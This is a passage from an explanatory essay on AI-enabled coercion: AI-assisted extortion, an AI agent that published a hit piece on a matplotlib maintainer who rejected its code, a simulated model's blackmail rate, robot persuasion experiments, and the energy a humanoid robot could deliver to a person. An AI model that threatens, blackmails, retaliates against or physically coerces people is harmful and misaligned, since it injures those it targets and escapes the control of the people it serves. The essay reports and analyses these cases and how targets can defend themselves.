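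A victim would be unwise to trust that promise. One of the AI's simulated "profit plans" proposes extorting the organisation while also targeting individual donors, with a sale of the data as a fallback. Victims of ordinary ransomware, which locks files, can tell that paying worked when the files open again. Anthropic (2025) notes that this criminal threatened exposure instead, and a victim who pays to prevent exposure can never be sure that the data will stay private.

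The case study is good evidence that AI lets one person threaten many organisations at once, because it comes from the company whose product the criminal used, which could see the activity directly. It doesn't show whether the threats worked, since it gives the sums demanded but not the sums paid.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent wrote a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) recounts that an account called crabby-rathbun had submitted a small change that was clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh closed it, and the agent replied with a link to the post.

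Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing the decision. Actuarial Review's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution* calls it retribution, which seems closer, because the post did the harm rather than threatening it. Once the post was public, accepting the code would not have made people forget it, so q and r were nearly equal and Shambaugh had little to gain by giving in. The post might work better as a threat to the next maintainer, who now knows that refusing code can lead to a post like this one.

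The agent's post did hurt Shambaugh. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had followed a link to the agent's blog rather than to his own account. But he did not give in, and the maintainers later decided that the change wasn't worth having anyway.

Who was responsible is less certain. The agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. He said he hadn't ordered the post or read it beforehand, and usually sent the agent replies of five to ten words. He also released the agent's personality file, which included the description "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to back down. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing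 as an AI. He bases much of his case on timing, because the code, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the agent researched and wrote its long posts faster than a person could have.

Those odds are the victim's own estimate, and nobody has verified the operator's story. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes the awkward fact that the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. Even so, this case is better evidence than the simulated offices are that an agent may turn against someone who refuses it, because the target was real and no researcher had closed off the agent's other options.

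### Ransom calls in a cloned voice

A fraudster can also threaten harm that he has no power to inflict. He copies a young man's voice from a recording, calls the man's mother, plays a few seconds of what sounds like her son crying, and says he will hurt the son unless she pays. The son is safe at work. A person makes this threat and uses AI only to produce the voice. The call is both manipulation and coercion, because the mother is choosing between paying and a danger that doesn't exist.

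The call can work even if she thinks it is probably fake. Suppose she would give £1 million to keep her son from harm, believes there is a 2% chance that he is really in danger, and assumes that paying would free him. By the compliance condition, she should then pay up to £20,000, because (0.02 − 0) × 1,000,000 = 20,000. So the voice only has to leave her with some doubt, and the fraudster has to keep her on the line so that she can't ring her son.

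It is hard to say how common these calls are. MIT FutureTech's *The MIT AI Risk Initiative featured in Rolling Stone* (2026) cites a count from a crowdsourced database of media reports, in which records of people using AI for disinformation and scams rose from 20 in 2022 to 211 in 2025. That count mixes ransom calls with fake advertisements and political fakery, and it rises whenever journalists cover the subject more. It shows little more than that AI-assisted deception in general is getting more attention.

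### What the target can do

Each defence affects a different part of the condition. Verifying lowers q when the threat is a bluff. The mother can hang up and ring her son, or ask the caller something only he would know. Verification helps the organisations whose data the criminal had really stolen much less, since a sample would only confirm the theft.

Disclosing first reduces H. If the caretaker tells his wife about the messages himself, the AI has nothing left to reveal, though he still brings some of the harm on himself. In the worked example, refusing costs him £3,000 on average, so telling her is the better choice if it would cost him less than that. A hospital can't use this defence in the same way, because the records belong to its patients, and warning them about the theft doesn't make the records private again. Going public can also backfire. After Shambaugh told his story, the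 news site Ars Technica ran an article that attributed AI-fabricated quotations to him, then later took it down.

Reporting brings in people with more power than the target. If the caretaker tells the building's owner, the owner can change the lock or post a guard, and the AI may then have no use for the caretaker. Anthropic banned the extortionist's accounts and passed technical details to its partners, which may have protected later victims but could not bring back the stolen copies. Reporting also requires an identifiable person to report, but the operator of Shambaugh's attacker was anonymous and switched between several companies' models, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

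Refusing to negotiate keeps information from the threatener. In the worked example, an AI that knew the caretaker's numbers would ask for something costing him just under £1,000, and he would give it. Haggling helps an AI that doesn't know the numbers find that figure. A firm policy of never paying may also deter a human criminal, who has limited time and would rather spend it on someone likely to pay. It should deter an AI less, because an AI isn't short of time in the same way.

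The easiest defence is to prevent threats before they happen, which is mostly up to whoever sets up the AI. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use anyone's personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, which is still far too high to rely on. Anthropic also recommends requiring human approval for any action that can't be undone and limiting what an AI can read. For example, an assistant that plans a caretaker's shifts can't threaten to send his private messages to others if it has no access to them.

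## Does a robot's body make it more persuasive?

So far the caretaker has dealt only with calls and messages. Suppose the AI now sends a robot to the building. The robot stands in front of him and asks him to open the door, giving the same reasons he has already read on his phone. It doesn't touch or threaten him. If he is more likely to agree this time, the robot's body has made the AI more persuasive, even though the robot used no force.

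### Having a body and being in the room

When a robot replaces a phone, the AI gains a body, and that body is in the same place as the caretaker. Experimenters can separate these two changes by putting a robot in another room and showing it to people on live video. That robot has a body but isn't with them, whereas an animated character on the same screen has no body.

*Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019) describes the "embodiment hypothesis", which holds that a physical body measurably affects how social interactions go and how people perceive them. A body might have this effect because it lets a machine communicate by gesture, gaze and how close it stands. But most robots designed for social interaction do no physical work, so Deng and colleagues ask when it makes sense to use one instead of a cheaper character on a screen.

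*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experiments that compared physical robots with virtual characters. Robots were more persuasive, and people viewed them more positively, when they were in the room than when they appeared on a screen. But people responded no differently to a robot and a virtual character when both were on a screen. Li concluded that the effect comes from physical presence rather than embodiment. If that is right, a person should find a video call from a robot no more persuasive than one from a cartoon character, but should find a robot at the door more persuasive than either.

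Li's survey suggests that a body adds little when people see it only on a screen. The survey can't show that physical presence would have an effect without a body, because experimenters can't put a character with no body in a room.

### Counting results and averaging them

A later review, *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025), covered 34 studies and found no significant difference between robots in the room and robots on a screen or in virtual reality. A second, the preprint *Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, found the same for people's acceptance of robots, using 30 studies with 1,944 participants.

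These reviews used a different method from Li's. Li looked at the direction of each result, meaning whether it favoured the robot in the room. Esterwood and colleagues turned each result into a correlation, r, which is 0 if presence made no difference and gets closer to 1 or −1 as the difference grows. They then took an average that gave larger studies more weight:

average r = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + …) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + …)

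Here n is the number of people in a study, which the researchers also adjusted for how reliably the study had measured its outcome.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose that in each of four experiments with 20 people, a robot in the room raises compliance by 5 percentage points. In a fifth experiment, with 320 people, it lowers compliance by 1 point. Counting the experiments in each direction favours the robot in the room by four to one. Weighting them by number of people gives an average increase of only (80 × 5 − 320 × 1) ÷ 400 = 0.2 points.

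Averages can also hide real effects. If people follow a robot more readily when it gives directions, and less readily when it tries to sell them something, the average could be close to zero even though presence mattered both times. Esterwood and colleagues estimated that between 64% and 79% of the variation among their studies, depending on the outcome, came from something other than chance. Their averages were also imprecise. For engagement, estimated from nine studies with 402 people, the plausible values of r ranged from −0.42 to 0.04. The data are therefore consistent with either a sizeable difference or almost none, so the finding of "no significant difference" doesn't establish that the two kinds of robot are equally engaging.

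The reviews also covered different outcomes. Li's survey covered persuasion directly. Esterwood and colleagues averaged results for how human the robot seemed, how strongly people felt they were with a real social partner, and how engaged they were. The preprint covered attitudes, trust, enjoyment, anxiety and use. A favorable impression of a robot doesn't guarantee compliance, since the caretaker could find it lifelike and pleasant and still refuse to open the door.

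The newer reviews don't overturn Li's finding about persuasion, but they weaken one explanation for it, that people are more easily persuaded by a robot in the room because it feels more like company. People's behaviour may also differ from what they report. Esterwood and colleagues note that an earlier meta-analysis found an advantage for physical robots on objective measures, such as behaviour, but not on people's own ratings.

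### Requests that people would rather refuse

The clearest evidence that presence matters comes from an experiment in which people moved books for a humanoid robot. Some had the robot in the room, and others saw it on live video. Both groups readily greeted it and cooperated with it. But people were more likely to follow an unusual request, to throw books away, if the robot was in the room. The robot and the request were the same in both conditions, so its presence probably caused the difference. Still, these people had not refused anything beforehand, and they may have assumed that the researchers did not mind losing the books.

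In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring and colleagues (2021) used a similar arrangement with people who had asked to stop. Participants practised finding hostile vehicles in low-resolution radar images until they felt ready for a test. A coach called Alex sat beside them or appeared on live video. Alex was a woman, a small humanoid robot (Nao) or a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner (a modified Roomba).

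When a participant asked to move on to the test, the coach urged more practice. It did this up to four times, more insistently each time, and on the fourth called more practice "absolutely essential". A fifth request ended the session without a test. The researchers adapted the coach's lines from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter pressed people to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks.

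After first asking to stop, people with a coach in the room carried on for an average of 15.6 minutes, compared with 11.7 minutes for people with a coach on video. This result is fragile because it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054) and passed it only when the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised beforehand (p = 0.047). The number of images people examined did not differ significantly between the groups. A third of the people in each group had a human coach, so the four-minute gap doesn't reflect the effect of robots alone.

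Whether the coach was human mattered far more. The researchers ran a second experiment with 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, this time with every coach in the room. They added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall.

| Coach | Extra practice by 60 civilians, in minutes | Extra practice by 91 cadets, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 | 27.6 |
| Nao, a small humanoid | 9.6 | 8.8 |
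| Modified Roomba | 9.8 | 11.4 |
| Baxter, a large humanoid | Not used | 7.8 |

The differences between the robots were not statistically significant, so neither a human shape nor a large body seems to have helped. The cadets were used to following orders, but they didn't obey the robots for noticeably longer than the civilians did.

The researchers acknowledge that neither experiment had a group without a coach, so nobody knows how much of the ten minutes of extra work people would have done on their own. Participants also believed that a test was coming, which gave them their own reason to continue, while the caretaker has no such reason to open the door.

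Researchers at the University of Manitoba had earlier given people the tedious job of renaming computer files by hand. *Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) found that people obeyed a robot less than they obeyed a human. In a larger series of experiments, *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) found that about half of participants kept working for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. It also compared robots with different bodies, found no effect on obedience, and suggests that obedience may depend more on how much authority people think the robot has.

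Two Polish experiments also compared a robot with a human. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) put a robot in the experimenter's role in a modified version of Milgram's procedure. Science in Poland reports that two people in each group withdrew, at the seventh and ninth buttons with the human experimenter and both at the eighth with the robot. With so few refusals, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the robot and the human.

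In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) found that people given boring work were less likely to obey a robot than a human. According to SWPS University, where the team carried out the study, 63% of participants obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed the human. Participants also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot.

These comparisons could help an AI choose between a robot and a hired person. They are much weaker evidence on whether a robot would be more persuasive than a phone, because they compared the robot with a human in the room. The robots in Haring and colleagues' experiments also couldn't argue back, since they spoke only prewritten lines and didn't respond to questions the script didn't cover. A robot running a chatbot's software could answer as quickly and with as many facts as the chatbot does, but experiments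 with scripted robots can't show what a body would add to that ability.

### Following a robot through smoke

People sometimes trust a robot far more than its performance justifies, which researchers call overtrust. Robinette, Li and colleagues staged a fire to see how far this would go (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016). Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes what happened to the 42 volunteers, most of them college students.

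A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side led each volunteer to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and drove around in circles. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. While the volunteer sat in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and the alarm went off. The volunteer opened the door and saw the robot, now lit up and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The way the volunteer had come in was marked with exit signs.

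Everyone followed the robot, even if it had performed badly earlier. People questioned its directions only when it also made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

None of these people had refused to follow the robot. They wanted to get out, and the robot was showing them a way. They also had a reason to cooperate. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers had said beforehand that they were testing the robot's ability to guide people.

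Urgency may explain much of the trust. The institute notes that in computer simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. We also can't tell from the staged fire how many people would have followed an illuminated arrow pointing the same way.

A follow-up suggests that some of the effect doesn't require a physical robot. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated building, a simulated guide robot and a crowd of animated people. The robot sent participants in a different direction from the crowd, and participants were more likely to follow it if it explained why.

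The staged fire is therefore better evidence about manipulation than about persuading someone who has refused. The caretaker can refuse a robot that asks him for the key. But if it arrives in a smoke-filled corridor and tells him to unlock the back door so the tenants can get out, he may not stop to ask who sent it.

### The experimenter behind the robot

In most of these experiments, a researcher introduced people to the robot. Haring and colleagues call the experimenter the "true" authority in their study and the coach's authority only delegated. A participant who gives in to a robot in a university laboratory may be deferring to the university. The coach's feedback may also have weakened what authority it had, since several people in the study complained afterwards that the feedback hadn't helped them.

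The robot at the caretaker's door has no researcher backing it, so it would have to get its authority elsewhere, such as from a fire service's colours or a message that seems to come from the owner. If Geiskkovitch and colleagues are right about perceived authority, a convincing disguise might matter more than the robot's shape. The caretaker could then protect himself as he would against a cloned voice, by ringing the fire service or the owner.

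The studies are also small and short. Haring and colleagues' first experiment had ten people for each combination of coach and setting. The studies that Esterwood and colleagues reviewed averaged 41 to 63 participants, depending on the outcome. Of 60 studies of persuasive robots published up to 2019, 87% took place in laboratories, usually with a hidden person operating the robot. Only two of the 60 followed people over several weeks or months.

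Novelty is hard to rule out as an explanation for a robot's persuasiveness. Someone who has never met a robot may do as it asks out of curiosity, and lose interest by the third visit. Familiarity could also make people more likely to comply. A caretaker who sees the same robot deliver parcels every morning might open the door to it without thinking.

### When looking human makes a robot less convincing

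A body can also make people more suspicious. *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* (2025) reports five experiments on robots that work as sales staff. When a robot was trying to persuade customers, they saw it as less sincere if it was more human-like, and this affected their attitudes and behaviour.

The explanation draws on persuasion knowledge, marketing researchers' term for what people know about the tactics others use on them. Most customers know that a salesperson gets paid to sell. A robot that seems more like a salesperson may therefore remind customers of this, while a plain machine may not. The caretaker knows why the robot is at his door, so a friendly face might only remind him that someone chose it to win him over.

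What a robot says may also matter more than whether it has a body. In a laboratory experiment, 54 people took turns joining pairs of humans, physical robots or virtual characters who stood facing each other. One member of the pair invited them to stand on the far side, which meant walking further. Humans, robots and virtual characters did not differ significantly in persuasiveness, but the wording and gestures of the invitation affected how well it worked. A direct, friendly invitation worked better than a hint.

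### Does fear of the robot play a part?

If the caretaker opens the door because he fears the robot will hit him, the robot hasn't persuaded him, even if it has spoken politely throughout. This would be closer to coercion, and an experiment that recorded only whether he opened the door would not show the difference.

Fear is an unlikely explanation for several of the results. The Manitoba robot was a Nao, 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice, and the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) describes it as "harmless-looking". About half of the people still kept working for it. Haring and colleagues added Baxter partly because they thought a larger robot might seem more imposing, but the cadets did not practise longer for it than for the small robots. The preprint on acceptance found no significant difference between people's anxiety about robots in the room and about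 virtual ones, although being anxious about a robot is not the same as expecting it to injure you.

The book experiment is harder to interpret. People kept further away from the robot when it was in the room than when they saw it on video. They may have been giving it the personal space they would give a person, or keeping out of reach of its arms.

One field experiment tested whether a more aggressive robot gets more obedience. On two Sundays, researchers placed a PR2, a large two-armed robot, in front of an exit of a public building. They recruited nobody in advance, so that people would respond to the robot and not to a researcher. The robot told anyone who approached that the exit was closed and to use another 30 metres away. In the milder version, it spoke and held a sign. In the more aggressive version, it had no sign, but if someone kept coming, it rose and spread its arms, moving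 faster if the person approached faster.

People rated the aggressive version's aggressiveness at 2.35 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.73 for the milder one. But a smaller share obeyed the aggressive version (29 of 48, or 60%) than the milder one (29 of 37, or 78%). Among people who met the aggressive version, those who obeyed rated it slightly less aggressive than those who walked past did. The researchers suggest that trust mattered more than intimidation, and that some people may have disobeyed because they felt the robot was threatening their freedom to choose.

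This is weak evidence against fear as an explanation. The difference in obedience could be chance, and removing the sign may have made the instruction less believable. The results on safety are also ambiguous. When asked how safe they felt, people who obeyed gave an average answer of 2.92, and people who disobeyed gave 2.33. The researchers took higher numbers to mean people felt safer, but their questionnaire defined 5 as "extremely unsafe". If people answered the question as written, those who obeyed felt less safe, as we would expect if fear had played a part.

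The robot also posed little real danger. Its base stayed still, its arms stopped moving when anyone came close, and there was enough room to walk around it. The study shows how people react to a robot that makes threatening gestures, but not how they react to one they believe will hurt them. Testing that would require making people believe they were in danger, and the researchers note that most studies avoid even slight risks to participants' safety for ethical reasons.

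## What can a robot obtain by force, and what can it not?

If the caretaker hears the robot out and still says no, a strong enough robot could act without his agreement. It could carry him into another room, stand in a doorway so that he can't leave, or hold his wrists so that he can't reach a phone. It could injure or kill him. It could also take the key from his belt, cut a cable or break the lock.

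Force is therefore good for stopping people from acting. If the AI only needs to keep the caretaker from ringing the police for ten minutes, holding him is enough. Force is much less useful when the AI needs him to do something. Schelling made the same distinction between taking a thing and making someone give it.

### A door with a code

If a keypad replaces the lock, the robot needs a six-digit code that the caretaker has memorised and never written down. It won't find the code by searching his pockets. It can grip his hand and push his finger onto the keys, but it still doesn't have the code. If it kills him, it may destroy the only copy in the building.

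If the caretaker had to use a fingerprint reader instead of a code, the robot could press his finger against the glass, much as the man in Hayek's example has his signature traced for him. The robot can't physically move the code in the same way, because it exists only in the caretaker's memory and he has to choose to say it.

The robot may still get through the door without him. It could break the door down or watch him type the code the next morning. If the keypad never locks anyone out, it could try every combination. At one attempt every five seconds, that would take 14 hours for a four-digit code and 58 days for a six-digit one. These methods work because the door is a physical object with few possible codes. Breaking a disk encrypted with a long passphrase won't help the AI read it, and the AI could never try every possible passphrase.

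If the AI needs the caretaker to say the code, the robot can hurt him and promise to stop when he does. Twisting his arm is force, but getting the code this way is coercion, because he decides whether to say it.

### Answers given under pain

A person in pain has a reason to say whatever will end it. If the caretaker knows the code, giving it might stop the pain, but a false code might also stop it until the robot types it in. If he doesn't know the code, he can't prove that he doesn't, and the only answer he can give is a made-up number.

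Suppose ten people work in the building and one of them knows the code. The robot hurts each person until they give a number. Even if the one who knows the code tells the truth, nine of the ten numbers are wrong. The robot can test all ten within a minute on a simple keypad. If the keypad shuts down after three wrong attempts, the robot has only a 30% chance of entering the right number.

A door code is close to the best case for an interrogator because it is unusually easy to check. If the robot asks whether the caretaker has already warned the owner, it has no similarly easy way to test the answer. Courts in early modern Europe tortured people suspected of witchcraft, and many confessed and named accomplices. The interrogators got detailed answers about crimes that nobody had committed, and they had no independent way to discover that the answers were false.

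Pain and fear can also make people forget things they know, and a man who has just been hurt may mix up two digits of a code while trying to comply. The robot can't easily tell this mistake from a lie. If it responds by hurting him more, he learns that answering doesn't protect him, and he has less reason to answer.

Pain can still produce the truth. Some people would give up a door code at the first blow, and the AI would need only a few correct digits. But the AI could confirm the code only by trying it, and some alarm systems accept a second code that opens the door while silently calling for help.

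### Work that takes months

Suppose instead that the AI needs the caretaker to keep the building's old boiler running through the winter. The robot can lock him in the boiler room, but it can't make him notice that a valve sounds wrong. He can work slowly, forget a step, or leave a fault that will show up in February.

To catch this, someone has to know what good work looks like and watch for it. An AI might know more about boilers than the caretaker does and need him only for his hands. It could then follow every movement through a camera and correct him. Supervision gets harder as more of the work depends on judgement that the overseer can't see. An overseer can easily count bricks, but may not be able to tell whether an engineer who failed to find a fault was really looking for it.

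Slave owners and prison camps extracted enormous amounts of labour, including skilled labour, from unwilling people. They used threats, overseers, and often small rewards, which all gave the victims a reason to work. An AI that tried the same would need robots or people to guard the workers day and night. A battery-powered robot has to stop to recharge or change its battery, so even one worker would need more than one guard.

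### How hard a heavy robot hits

For the things that force can accomplish, the robot's weight, speed and shape matter. Some humanoid robots, which have roughly human bodies, now weigh nearly 200 pounds, or 91 kg, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in July 2026. Walking at 1.5 metres per second, a robot of that weight has this much energy of motion:

½ × 91 kg × (1.5 m/s)² ≈ 102 joules

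If it falls and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, gravity releases seven times as much:

91 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.8 m ≈ 714 joules

A 91 kg robot moving at 1.5 metres per second carries about 102 joules of kinetic energy, where a joule is about the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre. A man of the same weight walking at that speed carries the same energy, and people that size bump into each other without serious injury. But a man is mostly soft, and he usually slows down when he sees he is about to hit someone.

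Limits are much stricter for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. The best-known ones come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) introduced in 2016. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), these limits draw on a study in which University of Mainz researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. They also draw on earlier German recommendations about minor injuries.

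The limits are set where pain begins, well below serious harm. As *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains, the specification treats any unintended contact as a hazard and does not allow even slight injuries.

Because the Mainz tests used slow pressure, the specification allows at least twice the force for an impact lasting less than half a second. In an example from *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), the limit is 280 newtons for the first half-second and 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14 kg suitcase, after that.

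The specification treats flesh as a spring to turn a force limit into an energy limit. A spring of stiffness k compressed by a force F stores F² ÷ 2k of energy. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the specification's forces and stiffnesses, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Body region | Force limit for sustained contact (newtons) | Stiffness (newtons per millimetre) | Energy stored at the limit (joules) |
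|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 0.03 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 150 | 0.06 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.13 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 0.39 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 0.61 |

Not all of the robot's 102 joules would go into the caretaker's chest, because the impact would also push him backwards. Zanella and colleagues derive the share that squeezes the tissue from the robot's mass, the mass of the part of the body that it hits, and its speed:

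energy into the tissue = ½ × (robot mass × body mass) ÷ (robot mass + body mass) × speed²

The specification assigns the chest a mass of 40 kg. For a 91 kg robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, the formula gives an energy of about 31 joules. Doubling the permitted force for a brief impact quadruples the permitted energy, to about 1.6 joules. The collision would therefore have 20 times the permitted energy and about 4.5 times the permitted force. The robot would have to slow to about a third of a metre per second to stay within the limit.

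A wall behind the caretaker makes this much worse because he can't move backwards. Nearly all 102 joules then go into compressing his body, about 260 times the limit for sustained contact with the chest. These estimates are high because they treat the robot as a single rigid block that doesn't brake, whereas real robots have joints that give.

A robot designed to work near people can be far gentler. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot whose energy peaked at 0.295 joules in the zone where it slows down for people. The walking humanoid carries about 350 times as much.

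ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. According to Zanella and colleagues, the second part includes the contact limits unchanged. The new edition also stopped treating any robot as collaborative in itself. Engineers now have to show that a particular use is safe, because a gentle arm can become dangerous when someone bolts a blade to it. But ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the revised standard, does not apply to military, law-enforcement or consumer robots, or to service robots that the public can approach. The limits are useful for judging the robot at the caretaker's door, but its makers may not have had to design it to meet them.

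### From pain to injury

Research on dead bodies gives an idea of how much energy it takes to fracture a skull. *A Review of the Compressive Stiffness of the Human Head* (Thompson-Bagshaw, Quarrington and Jones, 2022) includes two series of experiments in which researchers fixed heads in place and struck them. In one, impacts of 47 joules from a small disc fractured the frontal bone, behind the forehead. In the other, a rod fractured it at between 65 and 128 joules. In a third series, researchers let the heads fall freely, and landing with about 10 joules did not fracture them.

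A robot walking at 1.5 metres per second carries enough energy to break a skull, but it probably wouldn't deliver that much to a standing man's head. His head can move away, and the specification counts it as only 4.4 kg, so the formula gives about 5 joules. If his head is against a wall, most of the robot's 102 joules could reach it. He might also hit his head on the floor if the robot knocks him down.

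A falling robot is more dangerous. Much of its 714 joules would go into the floor and its own frame, but if a tenth (71 joules) reached the head of someone lying on concrete, it would be within the range that broke bones in the experiments. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the Wall Street Journal that a humanoid that loses power can "fall over and crush you". Neura Robotics, a German company, says its 80 kg humanoid will collapse onto itself if it can't recover its balance.

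The harm depends on the shape of the object as well as its energy. In an example from Zanella and colleagues, a needle may cause sharp pain while a foam ball delivering the same energy causes little or none. A robot would therefore need much less energy to injure the caretaker with a metal tool than by pushing him with a padded arm. Swinging an object also adds speed. *Biomechanical effects of sex and bat size on head-directed blunt strikes* cites a simulation in which a bat caused severe injury at roughly 55 joules.

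These numbers make it plausible that a heavy humanoid could injure a person or knock them down, but they don't establish that it could catch and hold someone who fought back. Holding someone takes balance, grip and quick reactions, and a robot that tips over easily might injure the person by accident while failing to restrain them.

### Recorded accidents and a disputed test

Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that they were unaware of anyone whom one of their robots had seriously hurt or killed. These companies have products to sell, and their statement covers only what they have heard about. Few humanoids work close to people, either. Agility, an American maker, has robots at a car-parts factory, but they work inside a plexiglass cage. We can infer little from this record about how safe the machines would be in a corridor full of tenants.

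The publicly reported incidents have been minor. The Wall Street Journal mentions a humanoid that kicked a small child during a performance in China and another that danced out of control in a restaurant. In March 2026, a woman in Macau looked up from her phone and found a humanoid behind her. CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* (2026) reports that the robot never touched her but that she needed hospital treatment after the shock.

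Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes two more cases. During a demonstration in China, a humanoid kicked its developer and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged a second kick and was unhurt. In an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer pushed a humanoid kept as an attraction. The robot then moved towards him and appeared to kick until staff stopped it.

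Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, estimated that its humanoid robot Figure 02 hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. In a lawsuit against the company, he alleges that the robot moved at "super-human speed" in impact tests and hit with twenty times the threshold of pain, as Futurism reports. He filed the complaint in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025 and says the company fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

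Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. According to a summary by the law firm DDG, the robot narrowly missed an employee, and Figure AI allegedly had no formal system for reporting such incidents. Figure AI denies the allegations. According to Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, the company says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will discredit his claims in court.

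His two comparisons may not use the same measure. If the threshold of pain means the specification's 130 newtons for the skull, twenty times that is 2,600 newtons. In the experiments that Thompson-Bagshaw and colleagues reviewed, the frontal bone broke at an average of about 2,000 newtons under the small disc and 4,700 under the rod. Both are more than half of 2,600. Gruendel may have meant a different part of the body or a different test, and without the measurements an outsider can't tell whether the skull claim is right.

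### Who made the robot do it?

It can be hard to tell from video whether a robot hurt someone by accident, because a user misused it, because a person was controlling it remotely, or because the AI chose to.

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) also treats attackers who hijack someone else's robot as a separate threat from users who misuse their own.

By these distinctions, none of the reported incidents is good evidence that an AI itself decided to use force. A man was operating the robot in Macau. The Indian Express' *‘Tech needs manners’* (2026) reports that it was following programmed instructions under remote supervision, and that the person in charge said it had only been waiting for the woman to move. The developer in China was holding a remote control. Adevărul notes that the kicks in Saratov might have come from the robot's programming, from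 sensors that detected the push, or from someone controlling it remotely.

None of these robots used force to get something a person had refused to give, either. The shop robot looked as if it was retaliating, but it didn't demand or take anything. The incidents show that humanoids sometimes hit people, but not whether an AI could overpower the caretaker to reach a door, because that would require it to choose a goal, deal with his resistance, and keep going when its first attempt failed.

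### What humanoids can do for now

Limited autonomy still seriously restricts what a robot can obtain by force. Fully automated humanoids were still rare when CBS News reported on the Macau case, and most of the impressive displays were pre-programmed or remote-controlled. A robot that can do a backflip on a familiar stage may still be unable to follow a man down an unfamiliar staircase.

Factory work is stronger evidence of what robots can do repeatedly. According to Futurism, Figure AI says its Figure 02 robots worked for 11 months on an assembly line at a BMW plant in the United States and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. If so, the robots can keep doing a useful task for months. But car parts don't resist being handled, and a factory can put them in the same place each morning.

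Robots' hands are another weak point. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* notes that in factories where people and robots work side by side, robots do the work that needs endurance, speed and accuracy, while people keep the tasks that need dexterity, experience or complex problem-solving. Taking a key off a moving man's belt needs all three of those human skills. Breaking the door might need only weight and a hard tool, so a robot too clumsy to take the key could still get through.

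The machines also depend on outside support. Sinha and colleagues write that many of the AI models that control robots are too large to run on the robot itself, so they run on remote computers, and the robot needs a connection to them. Robots also still need people to repair them. Ghoshal (2026), in *Japan's first robot ambulance works the 9-1-1 lines for humanoids*, describes a van that the Japanese company GMO planned to put into service in September 2026 to take a human engineer to humanoids that have broken down.

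## What changes when armed machines can threaten people or replace soldiers?

A robot too clumsy to take a key off a caretaker's belt while he is moving may still get the key if it carries a gun. The caretaker may put the key on the floor and lie down because he expects to be shot if he runs. Russian soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to machines in much this way, though people were controlling the machines.

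Armed robots could also affect people who never meet one, because a ruler who used them against his own population would need fewer people to agree. Without robots, he has to get soldiers and police to use force, and they sometimes refuse.

### Surrendering to a robot

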